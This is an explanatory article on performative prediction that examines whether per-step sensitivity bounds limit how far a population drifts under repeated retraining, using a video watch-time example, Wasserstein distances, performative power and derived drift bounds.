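# Do per-step sensitivity bounds in performative prediction limit how far a population drifts?

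## Retraining on a population that the model has changed

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. Most prediction theory assumes a fixed population. A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect the rain, so a forecaster can expect patterns in old records to hold. Predictions about people often do affect the outcome, because people act on them. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would itself cause economic activity and so alter the outcome, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2020, set out the machine-learning framework and proved the convergence result from which most later work starts.

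Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a video site that trains a model to predict how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predicted watch times more prominently. Visitors then watch those videos for longer, so the site trains its next model on viewing that the earlier predictions partly caused. Perdomo and colleagues give a lending example, in which a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant who looks risky, and the high rate makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the traffic gets heavier.

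### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues describe this feedback with a distribution map, D. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, then D(θ) is the population distribution that results from deploying the model with those parameters. "Population" here means the data that the site would collect after deployment, both people's features and their outcomes.

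The map simplifies the population's response in two ways. First, it has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same population, whatever came before. (A population with memory needs a map that also takes the current population as an input.) Second, it leaves out time. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that D(θ) is the population after it has finished adjusting, which might take hours for traffic and years for loan applicants.

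The simplest useful example has one video and one parameter, θ, which is the model's prediction of average weekly watch time in hours. In the baseline population, before the site deploys a model (θ = 0), visitors watch for 1 hour on average. When the model predicts θ, the site shows the video more prominently and every visitor's watch time rises by εθ hours, so the mean of D(θ) is 1 + εθ. Here ε is the strength of the feedback. At ε = 0.5, a prediction of 1 hour adds half an hour of viewing. Hardt's watch-time model has the same form, with a fixed signal (he suggests the quality of the video) plus a multiple of the prediction. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) includes an experiment on nearly the same problem, with a mean of 10 + 0.1θ.

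### Repeated retraining and stable points

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model with parameters θ does on a data point z. Repeated retraining, which the literature calls repeated risk minimisation or RRM, is the rule

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₖ).

Under this rule, the site deploys a model, waits for the population to respond, finds the model that best fits the new population, deploys that one, and repeats. The rule is an idealisation because it assumes that the site sees the whole population and finds the exact minimiser. The site also chooses each model as if the new population would not change.

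A stable point is a model θₛ that is optimal for the population it produces, so retraining on D(θₛ) returns θₛ. The site can check for stability by retraining on records it has already collected under the current model and seeing whether performance on them improves.

However, a stable parameter may not be the one with the lowest loss after deployment. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the model's own score. With a natural bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, their formulas give a stable parameter of 0.25, but the loss after deployment is lowest at about 0.33. The larger value moves the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict.

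### Measuring the response

To state when retraining settles down, one needs a distance between populations. The standard choice in this literature is the Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, also known as the earth mover's distance. It descends from a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781 and that Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, retell: how to move a pile of sand into a ditch at the least cost. W1 is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. As a formula,

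W1(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings of P and Q, of the average of ‖z − z′‖.

A coupling pairs the mass of P with the mass of Q, and it may split the mass at one point between several destinations. Suppose one population has two visitors who watch for 1 and 3 hours, and another has two who watch for 2 and 5 hours.

Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 5 gives an average difference of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 hours. Pairing 1 with 5 and 3 with 2 gives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 hours, so W1 is the smaller average, 1.5 hours.

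Sensitivity then ties movement of the population to movement of the model. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The sensitivity ε is the largest ratio of change in the population to change in the parameters. At ε = 0 the model has no influence and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. In the watch-time example, the sensitivity equals the feedback strength ε. Going from θ′ to θ shifts every visitor by ε(θ − θ′) hours, and no transport plan has a smaller average distance, because that distance is always at least the difference between the two means. Sensitivity has no sign, so a population with mean 1 − 0.5θ, where higher predictions reduce watch time, is as sensitive as one with mean 1 + 0.5θ.

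This is a demanding condition, because one constant has to cover every pair of models. Perdomo and colleagues describe a population in which every outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A tiny step across ½ changes every outcome by 1, so no finite ε satisfies the condition, and under squared loss the retrained models alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps commonly arise whenever decision-makers choose actions by putting a threshold on a prediction. Nobody can simply look up ε, either. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected a distribution map from real deployments; experiments use invented populations, or real data with a modelled response added.

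### Two conditions on the loss

The remaining conditions concern the loss, which the designer chooses. Write ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the model parameters, that is, its slope in each direction. The loss is γ-strongly convex if, for all θ, θ′ and z,

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

The first two terms on the right are the straight-line approximation to the loss at θ′, and the last requires the loss to rise above that line at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ. This makes the loss bowl-shaped around its minimum. If it were nearly flat there, a slight change in the data could move the minimiser a long way.

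The second condition limits how much the data can tilt the bowl. The loss is β-smooth in the data if, for all θ, z and z′,

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Moving a data point by one unit then changes the slope of the loss by at most β. (Perdomo and colleagues also required smoothness in the parameters; Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate the theorem for repeated retraining without it.)

The watch-time example uses the loss ½(y − θ)², where y is a visitor's actual watch time. The mean watch time minimises this loss over any population, so retraining means predicting the average of the latest records. The gradient, θ − y, changes by one unit when either θ or y changes by one unit, so γ = 1 and β = 1. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same loss and gives the same constants.

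### The convergence theorem

The three constants combine into one number, the contraction factor κ = εβ/γ. Take any two models, deploy each, and retrain each on the population it produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two retrained models are at most κ times as far apart as the original two. If κ is below 1, every round of retraining pulls models together, and the theorem follows: there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model at a linear rate. In symbols,

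‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ κᵏ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

In optimisation theory, "linear" convergence means what most people would call geometric convergence, in which each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most a fixed factor κ. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) restates the result and notes that convergence slows as κ approaches 1. Guaranteeing a 99% reduction in the initial distance takes 7 rounds at κ = 0.5, 44 at κ = 0.9 and 459 at κ = 0.99, which would be 459 years if each round lasted a year.

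The ratio κ doesn't depend on the choice of units, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) observe in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. If the site records its prediction in minutes but leaves watch times in hours, ε and β each fall by a factor of 60 and γ falls by a factor of 3,600, so κ is unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that dropping any one of the three assumptions can break convergence. Their counterexample for strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and a population whose outcome is always εθ. The best-fitting model is −1 after any positive θ and 1 after any negative θ, so retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. The bound on κ matters too. In the watch-time example with ε = 1, each deployment leaves the mean one hour above the prediction, so successive models predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and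 no stable point exists. It is unclear whether real systems stay below the threshold. Hardt, for one, regards a model's influence in real settings as a first-order term, not an approximation error.

### The first two rounds

With γ = β = 1, the contraction factor in the watch-time example is κ = ε. Suppose ε = 0.5, which is well within the condition. The site trains its first model on the baseline population, whose mean is 1, so it deploys θ = 1. This raises the mean to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The site retrains on the new records and deploys θ = 1.5, which raises the mean to 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. The stable point solves θ = 1 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 2.

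| Round | Deployed prediction θ (hours) | Mean watch time afterwards (hours) | Mean minus prediction (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none (θ = 0) | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 0 |

To the site's engineers, this looks like success. The gap between prediction and reality halves with each round, and in the limit they find no reason in the records to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points, because the data a model produces at such a point contain no evidence against it.

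The visitors have gone from one hour a week to two. This could have happened without anyone at the site intending it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a model can achieve a low loss by learning, which means fitting the population as it is, or by steering, which means moving the population to where the loss is lower. Repeated retraining optimises only for learning, but the population still moved in this example.

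The convergence inequality bounds the distance from each model to the stable model. It has no term for the baseline population, so it does not measure that movement. The contraction factor alone does not determine how far the population moves either. At ε = 0.9 the condition still holds, and the mean settles at 10 hours. With a mean of 1 − 0.5θ, the contraction factor is 0.5 again, but the mean settles at two thirds of an hour, only 20 minutes from where it began. The theorem shows that the models settle, but someone worried about influence wants to know how far the population moved and whether keeping εβ/γ below 1 limits that movement.

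## Choosing a measure of drift and a starting population

Whether a condition on ε limits drift depends on how we measure drift. Reasonable measures give different answers even in small examples. Sensitivity isn't a measure of drift, although "per-step sensitivity" sounds like a limit on how far people move at each step.

### Sensitivity, movement per round and influence per interaction

Sensitivity is a ratio, so it limits movement only after one multiplies it by the size of the update:

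W1(D(θₖ), D(θₖ₊₁)) ≤ ε‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖.

In round 2 of the watch-time example, the site raised its prediction from 1 hour to 1.5, and mean watch time rose by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 hours. If an engineer had deployed a prediction of 11 hours instead, the mean would have risen by 5 hours with the same ε.

A cap on movement per round would rule that out by requiring W1 between one round's population and the next to stay below a fixed number of hours, whatever the update. Such a cap can hold even when sensitivity fails. In the population whose outcomes all flip between 1 and 0 as θ crosses ½, no round moves anyone by more than 1, but no finite ε satisfies the sensitivity bound. Even with a cap, drift can still accumulate over many rounds. A site that keeps movement under 0.1 hours in each weekly round can still add nearly 5.2 hours of viewing in a year.

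A cap on influence per interaction applies at an even smaller scale. Suppose no single recommendation can add more than one minute to a visitor's viewing. A visitor who sees 90 recommendations a week could still watch for 90 minutes longer, because the cap doesn't limit the number of recommendations. The cap also doesn't guarantee a finite ε. If the site recommends videos only when their scores pass a cut-off, a tiny change in θ can trigger all 90 recommendations at once.

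The size of an update also depends on how one measures it. Two large neural networks can have very different parameters and make identical predictions. If people respond only to the predictions, the population does not move, and ε‖θ − θ′‖ greatly overstates the movement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe Mofakhami and colleagues' variant of sensitivity, which measures the distance between the models' predictions instead.

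### Net displacement and path length

Write P₀ for the baseline population and Pₖ for the population after the k-th deployment. Two totals describe how far the population has moved by then:

net displacement = W1(P₀, Pₖ)

path length = W1(P₀, P₁) + W1(P₁, P₂) + … + W1(Pₖ₋₁, Pₖ).

W1 obeys the triangle inequality, so net displacement never exceeds path length. The two are equal in the watch-time example with ε = 0.5 because every round raises the mean. Both approach 1 hour.

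Total movement and net displacement differ when higher predictions reduce watch time. Suppose mean watch time is 1 − 0.5θ hours. The site deploys θ = 1, and the mean falls to 0.5. It retrains and deploys θ = 0.5, which raises the mean to 0.75, and the next round lowers it to 0.625. The moves of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on again add up to 1 hour, but the mean settles only a third of an hour below the baseline. Net displacement was largest after round 1, at half an hour, so someone who checks only the final population will miss that peak.

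Perdomo and colleagues' counterexample to convergence without strong convexity is a more extreme case. The loss is linear in θ, every outcome equals εθ, and retraining alternates between θ = 1 and θ = −1. If every outcome in the baseline population is 0 and the first model is θ = 1, the first deployment moves the population by ε and every later one moves it by 2ε. Path length after k rounds is therefore (2k − 1)ε, which grows without limit, while net displacement is ε after every round. With ε = 0.01, a thousand rounds give a path length of 19.99 and a net displacement of 0.01.

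| Population's response | Net displacement after many rounds | Path length after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1 + 0.5θ | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |
| Mean 1 − 0.5θ | approaches 1/3 | approaches 1 |
| Mean 1 + θ | grows by 1 each round | grows by 1 each round |
| Outcomes εθ, straight-line loss | stays at ε | grows by 2ε each round |

A small ε therefore does not by itself keep path length finite. Net displacement stays small in the last row because θ cannot leave the interval from −1 to 1. When the parameters have a bounded range, sensitivity limits the distance between any two populations the models can produce to ε times the width of that range. Without a bounded range, something else has to limit how far the parameters move.

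Without a sensitivity bound, the population can keep changing even when the model converges. Hardt proves convergence in a setting where deployment may change the mix of videos in the data in any way, provided that no kind of video appears or disappears entirely. Retraining in his setting fits the average watch time for each kind of video separately, so the mix doesn't affect the fitted predictions. He puts no smoothness condition on the mix. The share of news videos could keep swinging between 10% and 90% after ever smaller updates, which would make the population's path length infinite even though the predictions converge.

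Net displacement suits a reader who wants to know how different the population has become, while path length suits one who thinks each adjustment has a cost for people, even if a later one undoes it. Existing models of that cost tend to use net displacement. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the standard model of strategic classification, in which people alter their features to get a better decision, and measures the cost of an alteration from a person's original features. If a borrower opens a credit line in one round and closes it in the next, the cost is zero under that convention because the borrower has returned to the original features, whereas path length counts both changes.

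### Where to start measuring

Both totals need a baseline, and the theory allows several. Kehrenberg and colleagues keep the initial distribution separate from the distribution map. A firm trains its first model on the initial distribution P₀, and the population takes the form D(θ) only after the firm deploys that model. ε-sensitivity bounds the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′), but P₀ may not have the form D(θ) for any θ. ε-sensitivity therefore places no limit on the first shift, s0 = W1(P₀, P₁).

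The gap can be large. Suppose the video site had no recommendations before and launches them together with autoplay, which adds 3 hours of viewing a week whatever the model predicts. After any deployment, the mean is 4 + εθ. The sensitivity is the same as before because the extra 3 hours cancel when comparing two models. At ε = 0, every model produces the same population, so the usual definitions would class it as static even though viewing rose from 1 hour a week to 4.

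A null model closes the gap. This is a parameter value θ₀ whose deployment would reproduce the baseline, so that D(θ₀) = P₀. Sensitivity then covers the first shift as well:

s0 ≤ ε‖θ₁ − θ₀‖.

In the watch-time example, θ₀ = 0, and the first deployment at θ₁ = 1 moves the mean by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 hours. Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, which starts from 18,357 real loan records, includes a null model, the classifier whose weights are all zero. Applicants who face a classifier with weights θ shift the features they can control from x to x − εθ. When θ = 0, everyone gets the same score, no one gains by changing anything, and the records stay as they were. Setting θ = 0 also leaves the baseline data unchanged in models where each data point is a baseline value plus a multiple of θ, a form that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review.

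In each of these cases, the null model exists because the modeller chose a response that vanishes at zero. A real site may have no null model. If a deployed model predicts zero hours for a video, the site would presumably put that video at the bottom of the page, which is different from having no ranking. Without evidence that D(θ₀) matches the population before launch, it seems safer to measure the first shift separately.

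One could also start from the population as it is now. This suits a regulator who wants to know what the next change might do, but it leaves out any earlier drift. An auditor who arrives after round 2 of the watch-time example and takes the mean of 1.75 hours as the baseline will never record a displacement above 0.25 hours, although the mean ends up one hour from where it began.

The strategic-classification model in *Performative Power* also shows why the starting point matters. If acceptance is worth 3 units of effort more to a person than the best alternative, that person will never move more than 3 units from their original features. But someone who has already moved 3 units one way might, under a new classifier, end up 3 units the other way, which is 6 units from their current position. This is why Hardt and colleagues include a factor of 2 in their bound on movement from the current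 state. The 3-unit limit still caps displacement from the original features, and it depends on how much effort people are willing to make and does not involve ε.

### What W1 registers

The case for W1 as a measure of drift rests mainly on a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein. Call a quantity 1-Lipschitz if it changes by at most one unit when a person's data change by one unit. The theorem states that

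W1(P, Q) = the largest difference between the averages under P and Q of any 1-Lipschitz quantity.

The transport plan that minimizes average distance pairs points in one population with points in the other, and the average distance within pairs is W1. If a quantity changes by at most L units per unit of data, it differs within each pair by at most L times the distance between the two points, so its average differs between the populations by at most L × W1. For example, if the site earns 20 cents per hour watched, a net displacement of 0.75 hours after round 2 changes average revenue per visitor by at most 15 cents. A small W1 limits the change in all such averages, including ones that no one thought to track.

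An average can hide how the change is spread across the population. If everyone watches for exactly 1 hour at first, W1 is 0.01 when everyone watches for 0.01 hours (36 seconds) longer, and it is also 0.01 when one visitor in a hundred watches for an extra hour and the rest do not change. Someone worried about compulsive viewing would care a great deal about the difference.

Other distances in the same family separate the two cases. The Wasserstein-2 distance averages the squared distances and then takes the square root, which gives 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Another option is to count the people who changed. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of people whose data change in response to predictions. For a single round, it bounds W1 by that share times the largest possible distance between two data points. In the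 paper's illustration with German employment records, 1,816 of 60,147 people, about 3%, had changed at least one feature 14 days after losing their jobs. The paper stresses that there was no record of actual predictions, so the figure cannot isolate what a model caused. Reporting both the share and W1 is more informative than reporting either alone, because dividing W1 by the share gives a minimum for the average distance moved among those who changed.

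Thresholds are harder to handle because whether someone is above a cut-off is not a Lipschitz quantity. It jumps from no to yes over an arbitrarily small distance. If a group of borrowers each use 49.5% of their credit limit and a lender refuses anyone above 50%, a model that moves them all to 50.5% produces a W1 of 0.01 but raises the share above the cut-off from 0% to 100%.

A small W1 still limits how much the share above the cut-off can rise if few people start just below it. Under the optimal transport plan, at most W1/t of the mass travels a distance t or more. The share above the cut-off can therefore rise by at most the share that started within t below it, plus W1/t. If 2% of borrowers started within 0.1 below the cut-off and W1 is 0.01, the rise is at most 2 + 10 = 12 percentage points. This bound is loose, and it requires knowing how many people started near the cut-off.

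W1 also depends on units. With several features, a distance of 1 might mean one dollar of income or one credit line, and the feature with the largest numbers will dominate the total. Perdomo and colleagues rescaled the features in their simulation to unit variance, so a distance of 1 in any feature means one standard deviation. This is a sensible default, but it gives a standard deviation of income the same importance as a standard deviation of any other feature.

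### Following individuals

The most serious defect of W1 is that it compares two populations without tracking individuals. Suppose half the visitors watch for 1 hour and half for 3, and a new model leads the light viewers to watch for 3 hours and the heavy viewers for 1. Every visitor's viewing time has changed by 2 hours, but W1 is 0 because the distribution of viewing times is the same as before.

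| Change in watch time | W1 | Average individual change | Share of visitors who change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes from 1 hour to 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| One visitor in 100 goes from 1 hour to 2, the rest stay at 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Half go from 1 hour to 3, half from 3 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Counting the people who change does not necessarily solve this. Rodemann and colleagues formally define that number through the largest shift in the probability of any event, which again compares two populations, so their count would be zero in the last row of the table.

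Performative power, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a measure of a platform's ability to steer its participants, does follow individuals. For each participant u, let z(u) be the participant's current data, and let z_f(u) be the data that the same participant would have if the firm took action f, such as deploying a particular model. Then

performative power = the largest value, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

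where E averages over chance in the participants' responses and dist is a distance that the investigator chooses. If the firm's options include the model that makes light and heavy viewers trade places, its performative power is at least 2 hours, as against a W1 of 0.

An investigator can specify what kind of change matters by choosing the distance. It might measure the cost of remaking a channel for video creators, or the change in hours spent on one genre for viewers. The definition is causal because it compares each participant with the same participant under a different action.

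Hardt and colleagues prove that W1 between the current population and the one that follows an action never exceeds the average individual change, because W1 is the minimum average distance over all transport plans and matching each person with themselves is one such plan. So any two populations the firm could produce are at most twice its performative power apart. The factor of 2 is sometimes needed. If one model would add an hour to everyone's viewing and another would remove an hour, the performative power is 1 hour and the two populations are 2 hours apart.

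The gap between the two measures probably matters most for personalised systems. A single prediction for everyone, as in the watch-time example, tends to push people in the same direction, but a recommender that treats each visitor differently can push them in opposite directions, and those movements can cancel out in the population. In the strategic-classification model, Hardt and colleagues show that a firm that can tailor its decision to each person has as much performative power as participants' willingness to change allows.

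Performative power doesn't yet measure drift, because it is the largest effect the firm could have through any action at one moment, starting from the current state. A firm with great power that never uses it has caused no drift. A measure of drift would instead fix the models the firm actually deployed and compare each person's data before the first deployment with their data after round k. The average of those distances is at least as large as net displacement, by the same matching argument. But the average is the same whether everyone moves by 36 seconds or only one person in a hundred moves by an hour, and it doesn't account for thresholds.

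An individual measure also requires data on the same people at both times, whereas W1 requires only a sample from each population, and the samples may contain different people. The individual measure has no obvious value for someone who joined or left the site between those times.

Ordinary ε-sensitivity limits the W1 distance between populations, so it can't bound the individual measure. If switching models only makes visitors swap data values, the two populations are identical and ε can be zero, even though individuals have changed. A stronger condition would require each person's data to move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ between any two models. Perdomo and colleagues' simulated loan applicants meet this condition, which the paper uses to verify sensitivity, since a limit that holds for every person also holds for the population. The watch-time example meets it too, and because all visitors respond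 alike, the net displacement of 0.75 hours after round 2 is also the change in each visitor's weekly watch time.

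## Bounding drift when the population responds only to the current model

Although the convergence theorem compares models, one step in its proof compares populations, and that step implies an upper and a lower limit on drift. Both limits depend only on κ and the first shift, s0. They apply only if the population responds to the current model and not to earlier ones.

### The proof that retraining contracts

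Let G(P) be the model with the lowest average loss over a population P. Perdomo and colleagues based their proof on comparing a = G(P) and b = G(Q), the best models for two populations P and Q. Let F(θ) and H(θ) be the average losses of a model θ over P and Q.

Strong convexity comes first. It holds at every data point, so it also holds for the average F. Writing the inequality once from a to b and once from b to a, and adding the two, gives

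(∇F(b) − ∇F(a))·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

With a single parameter, this means the slope of F rises by at least γ for every unit of distance between a and b.

Since a minimises F, a small step from a towards b cannot lower F, so ∇F(a)·(b − a) ≥ 0. In the same way, a small step from b towards a cannot lower H, so ∇H(b)·(b − a) ≤ 0. One can therefore replace ∇F(a) with ∇H(b) and keep the inequality:

(∇F(b) − ∇H(b))·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

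The left side now involves two populations but only one model, b. It is the difference between the averages under P and Q of the quantity ∇ℓ(z; b)·(b − a). Because the loss is β-smooth in the data, this quantity changes by at most β‖b − a‖ when z moves by one unit. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem then caps the difference in averages at β‖b − a‖ × W1(P, Q). Dividing both sides by γ‖b − a‖ leaves

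‖G(P) − G(Q)‖ ≤ (β/γ) W1(P, Q).

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) state this inequality as a separate lemma in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* and credit it to Perdomo and colleagues' proof. In the watch-time example, G(P) is the mean of P and β/γ = 1, so the lemma reduces to the fact that the means of two distributions differ by at most the W1 distance between them.

If models θ and θ′ produce the populations P = D(θ) and Q = D(θ′), then by sensitivity W1(P, Q) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. The models retrained on P and Q are therefore at most (β/γ)ε‖θ − θ′‖ = κ‖θ − θ′‖ apart.

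Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any rule that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1, completes the proof. Each update to the model is at most κ times as long as the one before, so the updates have a finite total length and the models approach a limit. This limit is in the parameter set if the set includes its boundary. Retraining at the limit returns the same model, so the limit is a stable point. There cannot be a second stable point, because retraining would have to leave both points unchanged and also bring them closer together.

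No smaller factor than κ works in general. In the watch-time example, retraining multiplies the distance between two models by exactly ε. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that the existing convergence bounds for repeated retraining are tight.

### From models to populations

The lemma holds for any two populations, whether or not a model produced them, so it also covers the baseline. The drift bound that follows is derived from the lemma and sensitivity, and is not a theorem in either paper.

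One round of retraining takes a population P, fits the model G(P) and deploys it, which produces the population D(G(P)). For any two starting populations,

W1(D(G(P)), D(G(Q))) ≤ ε‖G(P) − G(Q)‖ ≤ κ W1(P, Q).

So a full round brings populations together by the same factor κ as it does models. Suppose the site trains its first model on the baseline P₀. One round turns P₀ into P₁ and the next turns P₁ into P₂, so the second shift, W1(P₁, P₂), is at most κ times the first shift, s0. The third is at most κ²s0, and so on. Adding up the first k shifts gives

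W1(P₀, Pₖ) ≤ path length ≤ s0(1 + κ + … + κᵏ⁻¹) = s0(1 − κᵏ)/(1 − κ).

If κ is below 1, the populations approach the one at the stable point. Call that population P\* and write d = W1(P₀, P\*) for the final net displacement. One round moves P₀ to P₁ and leaves P\* unchanged, so P₁ is at most κd from P\*. The triangle inequality then gives d ≤ s0 + κd and also s0 ≤ d + κd. Solving each for d gives the two-sided bound

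s0/(1 + κ) ≤ d ≤ s0/(1 − κ).

The baseline doesn't need a null model. In the autoplay example, mean watch time is 1 hour before launch and 4 + 0.5θ hours after any deployment. The site first deploys θ = 1, which raises the mean by 3.5 hours to 4.5. The second shift is half as large, 1.75 hours, and the mean eventually settles at 8 hours. The total displacement is 7 hours, which equals s0/(1 − κ) = 3.5/(1 − 0.5).

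The derivation does require the site to train its first model on the baseline. Suppose the site in the original example launches with θ = 0, a placeholder that leaves viewing unchanged. The first shift is then zero, but after the site retrains, the mean rises to 1.5 hours and eventually to 2. With a hand-picked first model, one has to apply the bound from P₁ onwards and add s0 separately:

net displacement ≤ s0 + W1(P₁, P₂)/(1 − κ).

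The loss must also satisfy its two conditions on the baseline data. Perdomo and colleagues require them only on data that some model can produce, which may exclude records from before the launch. This makes no difference for the squared loss, because its γ and β are the same for all data.

### The limits in the watch-time example

The first deployment, at θ = 1, raises mean watch time from 1 hour to 1 + ε, so s0 = ε. The mean settles at 1/(1 − ε), which is ε/(1 − ε) above the baseline. Since κ = ε, this increase is exactly s0/(1 − κ).

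If higher predictions reduce watch time, so that the mean is 1 − εθ, the first shift and κ are again both ε. The mean settles at 1/(1 + ε), which is below the baseline by ε/(1 + ε), or exactly s0/(1 + κ). So neither limit can be improved without further assumptions.

| Sensitivity ε | First shift (hours) | Final drift when the mean is 1 + εθ | Final drift when the mean is 1 − εθ | Ratio of the two |
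|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.47 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.50 | 199 |

When feedback is weak, the first shift nearly determines the final drift. At κ = 0.1, the upper limit is only 22% above the lower one. At κ = 0.99, a first shift of about an hour is compatible with a final drift of half an hour or of 99 hours. (The last figure would mean 100 hours of viewing a week, over 14 hours a day, so the straight-line response would presumably break down well before then.)

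The gap is due entirely to the direction of the response, and κ is the same in both directions. An investigator who knows which way people respond can conclude much more than the bound alone implies.

With more than one parameter, the population can also shift at right angles to the change in the parameters. Suppose the site has two videos, A and B, each with a baseline mean of 1 hour. Promoting A draws viewers on to B, while promoting B takes them away from A, so the means are 1 − 0.5θ_B for A and 1 + 0.5θ_A for B. The first deployment moves the means from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), a distance of 0.71 hours. They settle at (0.4, 1.2), which is 0.63 hours from the baseline. The bound allows any distance from 0.47 to 1.41 hours.

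### How much margin below 1 is enough

If κ is only known to be below 1, the final drift is finite but could be any size. In the watch-time example, setting ε = N/(N + 1) makes the population drift by N hours, and every such system meets the convergence condition. A useful limit on drift requires κ to be below 1 by a known margin. If κ is at most 0.5, the final displacement is at most twice the first shift, and if κ is at most 0.9, it is at most ten times.

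To guarantee a final displacement of at most H, it is enough that κ ≤ 1 − s0/H. For example, if the first deployment adds half an hour of viewing and the limit is 2 hours in total, a κ of at most 0.75 is enough.

When κ is close to the threshold, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the upper limit on drift. For example, raising κ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the limit from 10 to 20 times the first shift.

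By the same arithmetic, a modest weakening of the feedback can remove most of the drift. *Partially Performative Prediction* shows that when only a fraction 1 − α of the population responds to the model, the contraction factor shrinks to (1 − α)κ. Suppose ε = 0.9 and half the visitors ignore the recommendations. Mean watch time becomes 1 + 0.45θ and settles 0.82 hours above the baseline instead of 9, which reduces the drift by a factor of 11.

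A small recent shift is weak evidence that drift is nearly over. The argument that bounds total drift also shows that, after any round, the population's remaining distance to its final position is at most κ/(1 − κ) times the latest shift. This distance is no larger than the latest shift when κ = 0.5, but can be 99 times as large when κ = 0.99. In the watch-time example with ε = 0.99, weekly viewing still has 9.9 hours to rise when a round adds only 6 minutes.

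A single κ for the whole site is also set by its most responsive video. Hardt shows that when feedback differs from video to video, each video's stable prediction is its fixed signal divided by 1 minus its own feedback strength. Suppose a site has 100 videos, each with a baseline mean of 1 hour. If 99 of them have a feedback strength of 0.1 and one has 0.99, then κ = 0.99. The 99 videos gain 11 hours in total, while the remaining one gains 99 hours. An engineer who checked ten videos at random would miss the video with feedback strength 0.99 nine times out of ten.

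### Convergence fixes the destination, not the distance

When κ is below 1, there is only one stable point, so the final population is the same wherever the process starts. Suppose the watch-time site has ε = 0.5, but its visitors watched for 20 hours a week before launch because of an earlier, more aggressive design. If the response is still 1 + 0.5θ, the site deploys θ = 20 and the mean drops to 11 hours. It then falls to 6.5, then 4.25, and eventually settles at 2, for a total drift of 18 hours down. The mean for the site whose visitors started at 1 hour also settles at 2, after drifting up by 1 hour.

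Convergence therefore shouldn't reassure someone who wants the population to stay roughly as it was. If the first model, trained on the baseline, moves the population by a distance s0 above zero, the final population will be at least s0/(1 + κ) from the baseline. That is more than half of s0 because κ is below 1, so later rounds can undo some of the first shift but always less than half of it. Drift is zero only if the baseline is already the stable population, as it would be for a site whose visitors already watch for 2 hours.

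Hardt proves a stronger version for models in the watch-time family. If the feedback strength stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the distance between two runs that start from different models shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, even if the fixed signal and the feedback strength keep changing. The effect of the starting model therefore fades even if the runs never settle down.

How much of this applies to real people depends on how well the no-memory assumption fits them. In a memoryless population, the baseline affects later rounds only through the first model. But visitors who had watched 20 hours a week for years might well not drop to 11 as soon as the site changed its prediction.

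### Limiting drift without convergence

Drift is bounded even when κ is 1 or more, as long as no two models in the parameter set are more than Δ apart. Sensitivity then keeps the populations they produce within εΔ of one another (the diameter bound). Net displacement is at most εΔ if the set includes a null model and at most s0 + εΔ otherwise. The bound doesn't depend on the loss or on how the site chooses its models.

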